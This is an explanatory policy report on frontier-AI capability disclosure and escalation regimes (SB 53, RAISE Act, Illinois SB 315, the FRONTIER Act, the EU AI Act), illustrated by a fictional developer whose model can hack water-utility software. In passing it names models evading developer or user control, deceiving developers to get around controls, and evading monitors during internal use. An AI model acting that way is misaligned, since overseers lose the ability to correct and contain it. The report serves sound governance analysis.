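# Mandatory capability disclosure and escalation triggers for frontier AI

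## What is a capability disclosure regime, and what is an escalation trigger?

A capability disclosure regime is a set of rules that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report to a government, and sometimes to the public, what their models can do and how they determined this. An escalation trigger is a finding, failure or event that moves the government from reading these reports to acting on them. The action can range from asking a further question to ordering a developer to withdraw a model. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both contain parts of such a regime.

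Lawmakers and researchers worry mainly about models that could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, or escape human control. To learn whether a model has one of these abilities, a developer runs a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do when testers try hard to make it succeed. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes the tools, prompts, extra training and time that testers give the model. A model that fails a task after ten minutes may complete it after ten hours, so a test result means little without a description of the elicitation used.

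### Why governments want disclosure

A developer learns about its model before anyone else can, because it runs the training, holds the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), chooses the tests and keeps the results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) argued that if developers shared safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society, policymakers could write better-targeted rules.

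Developers don't fully know what their models can do either. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Even the developer cannot identify them from a model's design, so a duty to disclose achieves little unless it also requires developers to look for these capabilities.

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* argues that AI firms often control how risk information is produced and who sees it, and that they may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort it. A company can prevent such information from existing by not running a test, which leaves it with no result to hide. The paper draws on how tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies have handled damaging information. Those precedents are a warning, but they do not prove that any AI developer has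 done the same.

The case for disclosure does not depend on agreement about how large the risks are. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize most existing designs for AI legislation but still describe reducing uncertainty about these risks as arguably the main task of a frontier AI regime for now.

### The parts of a regime, in order

In this fictional example, a company called Calder is training a model called Heron. The law and figures are also invented. The example follows the outline of a scenario in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024), in which a company discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure.

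The law must first specify who has to report. Legislators usually base this on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Calder plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations on Heron and the law's threshold is 10²⁶, so Calder has to report before anyone knows whether Heron is dangerous. Reporting is deliberately required this early. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many precautions have to be taken before the danger is proven.

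Compute is a crude stand-in, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research singles out 10²⁶ operations as the point where catastrophic risk begins. They also cite o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have escaped a 10²⁶ threshold. Its strength came largely from extra computation while answering, which a count of training operations misses. They would rather apply the threshold to companies than to models, for instance by annual spending on AI research. Whichever threshold is used, it has to be public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* argues that officials can keep their test questions classified and still publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face a review.

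Halfway through training, Calder's testers connect Heron to hacking tools, leave it running for a weekend, and find that in four attempts out of ten it breaks into a copy of the control software that water utilities use, without human help. Calder's disclosure gives the result, the test conditions, the safeguards it plans, the protections on Heron's weights, and any use its own staff already make of the model. The law has to define "dangerous" precisely enough for Calder to know that it must report this result. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom said without being asked that existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, companies afraid of liability may flood the agency with trivial reports, while companies unsure of their legal protection may report nothing.

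Calder then needs to know where to send its report and by when. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a single government coordinator that would receive reports from "finders" (developers, hired testers, independent researchers), sort them, and pass the serious ones to "defenders" who can act. For Heron, the defenders include the civilian cybersecurity agency and the water utilities. Calder submits the report privately and before release because defenders can get ahead of a dangerous capability only while attackers either don't know it exists or can't access a model that has it.

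Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot by itself earn public trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) partly answers this objection by arguing that many key details should stay confidential and that outsiders would need expert judgment to interpret them anyway. Neither argument rules out a public summary of Heron's results once the utilities have repaired their software. Developers fear that an agency will leak their secrets. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the agency collect only what it clearly needs, set rules for how long it keeps the material, and let few people see it.

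A verifier, a public or private body independent of the developer, has to check the report. It repeats Calder's test with better tools and a longer run, and Heron now succeeds in seven attempts out of ten. The fictional law restricts any model that succeeds more than half the time, so Heron is under the threshold on Calder's figure but over it on the verifier's. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle this kind of disagreement between a company and the testers it hires. A law that sets a threshold without saying whose measurement counts leaves open whether a model like Heron is restricted.

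Suppose the law prefers the verifier's result. The trigger has now fired, and the agency turns to its escalation ladder, an ordered set of possible responses. O'Brien and colleagues list many possible rungs. A developer can limit who uses a model, how often and for what, pause its deployment, or take it out of service. Governments can order tests of other models of similar scale to learn whether the capability is already widespread. Companies that rent out computing power can refuse to host a model. For Heron, the agency chooses a middle rung. Calder must tighten security around the weights and hold back the public release, but engineers at the utilities get access at once because the model can help them find and fix the same flaws it could find for an attacker.

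Finally, the restriction needs a way to end. O'Brien and colleagues describe a pause that lasts until proper countermeasures exist, which is a loose condition. For Heron, the agency could specify that Calder may release the model when the utilities have patched the flaws and the verifier has failed to get past Heron's safeguards. In the 2024 scenario, a rival state builds a comparable model one year later, and its attacks achieve little because the patches are in place. This kind of restriction gives people time to put countermeasures in place, but if nobody has to use that time, or show what they did with it, the restriction can continue long after it has stopped protecting anyone.

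### Three kinds of trigger

Heron's restriction began with an honest report of a dangerous capability. Escalation can also begin with an incident, or with a report that is missing, late or false. The agency learns something different in each case, but people easily confuse them because all of them may end with the agency giving orders to a company.

In this example so far, Calder has done everything the law asked. The bad news is about the model, so the response should be to protect the weights, limit access and help the defenders. A fine would make no sense, and it would encourage other developers to test less. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, accordingly treats a voluntary briefing to government on a novel capability as information sharing, separate from incident reporting, and warns that legal ambiguity about what companies may share discourages them from sharing.

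If the deadline instead passes and Calder has sent nothing, the agency knows less than in the previous case. Heron may be dangerous or harmless, and Calder may be hiding something or may have misread the form. The agency should first try to get the information by setting a new deadline and, if Calder misses that too, by ordering an inspection or a compulsory test. It should also penalize the failure to report, more heavily the stronger the evidence that it was intentional. Anderljung and colleagues describe penalties ranging from publicly naming the offender to fines and, in egregious cases, exclusion from the market.

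It is harder to decide whether a failure to disclose should also delay the model's release. A late filing is poor evidence of danger, and an agency that blocks a product over one is using a safety power to enforce filing deadlines. But if Calder is about to release Heron and hasn't submitted the test that would show whether it can attack water systems, a short hold until the results arrive seems reasonable. If a company deliberately lies in a disclosure, the agency should decide on the company's penalty separately from any restriction on the model, which should depend on the results of an honest test.

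An incident is different again. Suppose Calder reported on time and accepted the restriction, and then a thief copies Heron's weights. Nobody has lied and Heron's capabilities haven't changed, but an attacker may now have the model. American state laws count theft of weights, along with harmful loss of control over a model, among their "critical safety incidents". Speed matters more than precision here, so a rough warning to the utilities within hours is more useful than a thorough account next month. The response must also go beyond the developer, because further limits on Calder's own release would do nothing about the stolen copy.

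One event can set off all three. If the investigation of the theft uncovers an alarming test result that Calder had withheld, the agency has to contain an emergency, assess a model and punish an offence. It does better to handle these separately, because the emergency may be over in a week while the case against the company takes years. If the model has since proved safe, its users should not have to wait for the case to end before they can use it.

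### From the 2023 proposal to the order's revocation

The regimes of 2026 have predecessors. A 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues proposed standards for safe development, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility, and mechanisms to make companies comply. The paper had 24 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. It recommended that governments start on standards and visibility immediately, and reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate.

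President Biden made reporting a legal duty on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broad models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, so the duty depended on the model's underlying ability. Companies had to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their adversarial tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would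 perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president secure supplies for national defence and demand information from industry. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that parts of the order overreached because earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises, not to regulate a technology. The objection is stronger against safety rules than against a survey of suppliers, which may explain why Commerce justified its data collection at such length by the needs of the defence industry.

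On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a rule to make the reports regular (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would notify Commerce of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer Commerce's questions, 14 days to resubmit an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify. Commerce would keep the answers confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, which were then above all or virtually all models in use.

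Most of the proposed rule covered the first half of the sequence that Heron went through, setting out who reported what, to whom and when. It provided for follow-up questions but not for independent testing, and its only escalation was a demand for a fuller answer. The rule specified no next step if a company reported that its model could design pathogens. It also did not require companies to report a dangerous result as soon as it appeared. O'Brien and colleagues had described some of these weaknesses in June 2024, three months before the rule came out. They found that no office acted as a clearinghouse for capability reports and that it was unclear which agency should respond to newer risks such as autonomous models.

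The proposal was still unfinished that November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. The revocation is one of 78 listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), whose statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy and does not mention AI. The federal reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Because it rested on an executive order, the next president could end it on his first day without a vote in Congress. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 takes up some of the same tasks, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes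 its oversight of advanced models as voluntary.

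## What must developers disclose under American state laws, and what has been proposed in Congress?

The federal reporting duty ended in January 2025, and three states have since passed laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York finalized the text of its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models operate in these states as well as everywhere else. The New York and Illinois laws borrow much of their wording from California's, which is the only one fully in force.

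### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the statute, which covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer is a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Calder, the fictional company training Heron, would come under the law on the day training began.

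Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which is defined narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Heron, which broke into a copy of the water utilities' software unaided, could meet this definition. It arguably would not if a criminal directed it through the same attack step by step, because a person would be supervising.

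A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, its security for unreleased weights and its handling of risk from internal use. California lets the company set its own thresholds. The company must comply with its framework but can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

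A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report mainly lists the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They don't have to describe how they elicited the model's capabilities, so Calder could report that Heron sometimes broke into a simulated water system without mentioning that the test lasted only a weekend.

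The statute defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a model that Calder uses only internally needs no transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Incidents have shorter deadlines. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied Heron's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, Calder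 would not have to report the theft. Amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One category, which still requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

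Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. These rules do not cover statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose Calder reports that Heron succeeded in four attempts out of ten, and a better-equipped tester later finds that it succeeds in seven. Calder has a good defence if its test was a fair attempt, but a weak one if its engineers chose to test for a weekend because they knew that was too short.

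Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, when a large developer fails to file a document or report an incident, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". Smaller frontier developers also have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The CalMatters (2025) report that the law targets only companies with $500 million in revenue is therefore accurate only for the fines.

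### How New York and Illinois differ

New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect, and many summaries describe the original version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the act with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original would have given the state's Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols. Under the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law and receives the reports.

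New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. New York's amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's law omits that phrase. The deadline for incident reports differs more. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In New York, a developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set any reasonable schedule itself.

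Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, which neither of the other states requires, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework can still pass such an audit. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a software vendor's summary, adds that the company has 30 days to publish the audit report. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) notes that incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The penalties, listed in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, match New York's.

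| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined by annual revenue |
| Content | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Framework, internal-use summaries, incidents, audit reports |
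| Recipient | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; state emergency management agency; Attorney General for incidents |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Regular |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for the most urgent |
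| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### What a state can do after an honest alarm

Suppose Calder truthfully tells California, in its internal-use summary, that Heron can attack water systems unaided and that its engineers use the model every day. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can do little with this summary beyond reading it. The statute lets the office forward incident reports and employees' complaints to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but that clause does not mention internal-use summaries. New York's law lets its office send such summaries to other government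 bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. Neither statute authorizes the state to order a new test, limit who uses a model, delay its release or withdraw it.

The California and New York laws mainly punish bad reporting rather than respond to dangerous capability, but both states can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If Calder has promised to test its safeguards before releasing a model that can attack infrastructure, and it releases Heron without doing so, the Attorney General can sue. A dangerous capability can therefore have a legal consequence, but only through a commitment that Calder wrote itself. Calder could have made a looser promise, or changed it before the release and published its reasons. The maximum fine is also the same as for failing to file a document, and paying it does not take Heron off the market.

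In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about what the model can do. However dangerous its model, a developer complies by filing the statement, and one that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can write rules to implement the act and can add reporting requirements, which would help it learn more about Heron but would not give it any power to restrict the model.

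Both acts leave other laws in place, so a state could still use whatever general powers it has over public safety. The legislatures' findings suggest that they expected different things from disclosure. California's legislature found that incident reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's version of the same sentence includes only "monitor effectively". New York's wording more accurately describes the powers that both acts create.

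### California's first year

The public knows little about what companies have filed under SB 53, mostly because the statute keeps the filings confidential. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' complaints are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymized report on incidents every year starting 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' complaints. Until then, outsiders can read the published frameworks and transparency reports but cannot tell how many incidents have been reported.

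New York and Illinois have even less of a record, since neither law takes effect before 2027. New York's duty to file a disclosure statement starts with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, and the new office must then publish a list of the large developers that have filed. The list will show which companies accept that the law covers them, but it won't include information about their models.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks when they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or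 creating a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Whistleblowers could reveal a test result that a company hid, but only if someone ran the test.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, is more favourable. It defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence before legislators commit to stronger rules. It treats some basic choices as still open a year after the law passed, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for California to build up its capacity for evaluation and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The writers are well informed but not detached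 from the subject. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, while a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Why internal use needs its own duty

A report due at release comes too late if the company has already used the model for months. Calder's engineers might have Heron write code, run experiments and search the company's systems long before any customer sees it. During that time a thief could steal the weights, or Heron could evade its monitors. Calder might also keep its best model for itself, and then the report would never be due. A later blueprint for federal law, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, cites evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. It therefore counts internal use as deployment.

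AI research is the internal use that could change fastest. If Heron does much of the work of building its successor, the successor may arrive sooner and then do even more of the work on the next model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe full automation of AI research and development as a challenge that California has yet to address. SB 53 requires developers to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but not to report how much of their research a model performs. Those summaries are due quarterly, so a company that gets an alarming result the day after filing may wait three months to report it.

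The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate proposal in Congress, is named for this problem. The FRONTIER Act and the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation cover internal use as part of a broader set of rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 22 July 2026. The bill has not become law, and its provisions may change given reports of a rewrite. As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps much of California's wording and adds the power that the states lack.

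The bill has three tiers. Any developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, which had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, must also publish a framework, hire an auditor every year and report on internal use. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it needs continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier. The spending test matters for a start-up that spends billions on training before it has many customers, because California would treat it as a small company. The Commerce Department could later raise any of these thresholds but not lower them, so the bill would still not cover a small but capable model like o1-mini.

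Some of the definitions are broader than those in the state laws. Theft of a model's weights is an incident even if no one is hurt, so Calder would have 72 hours to report the theft of Heron's weights. Catastrophic risks also include help with a "cyber weapon", which may cover the criminal who directs Heron step by step. The federal government would also receive an unredacted copy of any publication from which a developer has removed information. But the rule on false statements is weaker than California's. It applies only to statements in the transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate, so it would not cover a false summary of risk from internal use. Calder could still face prosecution under the general federal law against lying to the government.

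Section 8 gives the Secretary of Commerce a new power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that concludes a very large developer's model poses such a risk has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary. If this happened to Heron, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The Secretary would normally first give Calder notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if there were no time. The order would take effect as soon as Calder received it.

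Calder then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show Calder the information behind the order and has the burden of proving that adequate evidence supports it. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep Heron restricted, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days requires a new finding based on current facts. A violation costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully breaks the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

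Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once Calder meets them or the imminent risk is gone. Calder must get an answer within 14 days of applying to have an order lifted. These rules address restrictions that continue after they have stopped protecting anyone.

The word "imminent" gives developers less protection than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Under a literal reading, the Secretary only needs to show that a material risk of disaster exists now, not that a disaster is about to happen. That might be true of any highly capable model with poor safeguards. Courts could read the word more strictly, but they could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional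 claims. Calder could therefore be restricted for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence.

The bill would also make Section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that bypassed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases on unspecified criteria. This clause would require officials who cite imminent catastrophic risk to put their reasons in writing, but it would not stop them from restricting a model on other grounds.

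### Quarterly reports on automated research

The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation has no tiers. It would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model at 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for every company's framework, rather than accept whatever thresholds the company chose, and would check whether the company met them. Each framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or release. If the government and a company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would have to halt until they resolved the dispute. These rules would fill the gap in SB 53, because a truthful report of a dangerous capability would lead to consequences that the developer had not set alone.

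The group's main addition to disclosure concerns automated AI research. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their research AI has taken over and how well people still oversee it, using metrics that an auditor can check. They would also have to report any material change within four business days, the deadline that American securities rules generally set for listed companies to announce major events. For Calder, one possible metric is the share of experiments that Heron designs and runs without a researcher's approval. If that share rose from 10% to 60% in a month, the government would learn of it within a week. Under SB 53 it might never learn of it, because the figure is not an assessment of catastrophic risk.

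If every improvement in Heron's coding counts as "material", officials will receive more reports than they can read, but the company may conclude that nothing has changed if it decides for itself what counts. The company or an auditor can check a percentage on a stated metric more easily than the company's general impression. But a metric that suits today's research may miss a new way of working, so the government would have to revise the list of metrics.

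Americans for Responsible Innovation would also allow emergency orders, but would involve the courts much earlier than the FRONTIER Act would. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would protect Calder better against a weak case, but officials would have only three days to prepare for court, perhaps before anyone had repeated the test on Heron. The order would stay in effect for a limited time while the judge decided.

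The two proposals also treat the existing state laws differently. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of all three state laws. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Under the framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, compliance with federal law would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, and states could still pass stricter ones. The whole federal scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

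## How do Europe and Asia move from disclosure to restriction?

Unlike the American state laws, the European Union's AI Act ties disclosure to powers that escalate from written questions to removing a model from the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. South Korea and China also collect reports from developers, but South Korea's fines are very small and China's reports mostly concern unlawful content.

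### How a model comes under the European rules

Suppose Calder wants to sell Heron in Europe. Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and Heron will pass it when its training is one-thirtieth complete. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so the rules could cover a small but capable model like o1-mini. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the current figure as under review.

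Under Article 52, Calder must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Heron will cross the threshold. With a training run planned on this scale, Calder may know this before training starts. The notification only has to show that Heron meets the threshold, so at this point the Commission learns how large the model is but not what it can do. If Calder doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model if it finds out about Heron another way.

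Calder can argue in its notification that Heron is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. Calder bears the burden of proof, and capabilities are hard to demonstrate early in training, when there is no finished model to test. Article 52 does not suspend Calder's duties while the Commission decides. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, but the article does not offer this to developers of models that, like Heron, are covered because of the compute presumption.

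Article 55 then gives Calder four duties. Calder must evaluate Heron with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the machines it runs on. Calder must document its adversarial tests, but Article 55 does not require it to send the results to anyone until the Commission asks for them.

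### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these duties into procedures. Signing the code is voluntary, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter must send the AI Office a model report before placing a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

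The model report describes the model and its capabilities, the company's evaluations and their results, its safeguards, and any reports by outside evaluators. It also covers elicitation, so Calder would have to disclose that it tested Heron for only a weekend, which California does not require. Calder must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make it unacceptable. As in California, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but a signatory promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds the company's own limit. The AI Office can accept a shorter interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later if it believes the company is acting in good faith.

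The code also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for incident reports. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. ALLAI notes that the two-day period starts when the company becomes aware of the disruption, and that the company need only reasonably suspect its model was the cause. The deadlines bind only companies that have signed the code, although BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes them to the Act itself. If a thief copied Heron's weights, Calder would have five days to report the theft, even if the thief had not yet hurt anyone.

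The first report on an incident can be rough because more reports must follow. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must give an account of the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. To find incidents they did not witness, companies must also follow media reports and research papers and give users a way to report problems.

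A company that hasn't signed the code has the same four duties under Article 55, but it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, therefore has more freedom over the form of its reports and less certainty that the Commission will accept them. Article 55 presumes that a company complies only if it follows harmonised standards (formal European technical standards), although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories also have a "presumption of conformity". Signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker than a presumption, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

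### From a question to a withdrawal

In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, with formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. The AI Act allows but does not require the office to hold such a dialogue before each formal step.

Outside experts can prompt the AI Office to act. Article 90 of the AI Act allows a scientific panel to issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU, or that a model meets the test for systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members, none of whom may work for a model developer, and requires a majority (31 if the panel is full) to support an alert. Once the AI Office considers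 the alert complete, it has two weeks to take action or close it.

The panel may know little about Heron when it votes. If it wants information from Calder, a third of its members must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse to pass the request on. The Commission can use all its powers without an alert, so the alert is useful mainly because it forces officials to make a decision.

The Commission needs little justification to make a formal request for information under Article 91. It can ask for Calder's existing documents, or anything else it needs to assess compliance, as long as it states the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. It could ask how long Calder tested Heron, what tools it used, and whether its engineers tried anything else. Calder must answer, and risks a fine if the answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading.

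The Commission can also run its own tests on Heron. Under Article 92, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can test only if Calder's answers were insufficient to assess compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground does not require suspicion that Calder has broken the law.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, lets officials running these tests ask for the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can make Calder switch off logs that would show what they are testing. They can also hire independent experts, after considering any contracts those experts had with developers over at least the previous year. Such an evaluation could settle whether Heron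 succeeds in four out of ten attempts or seven out of ten.

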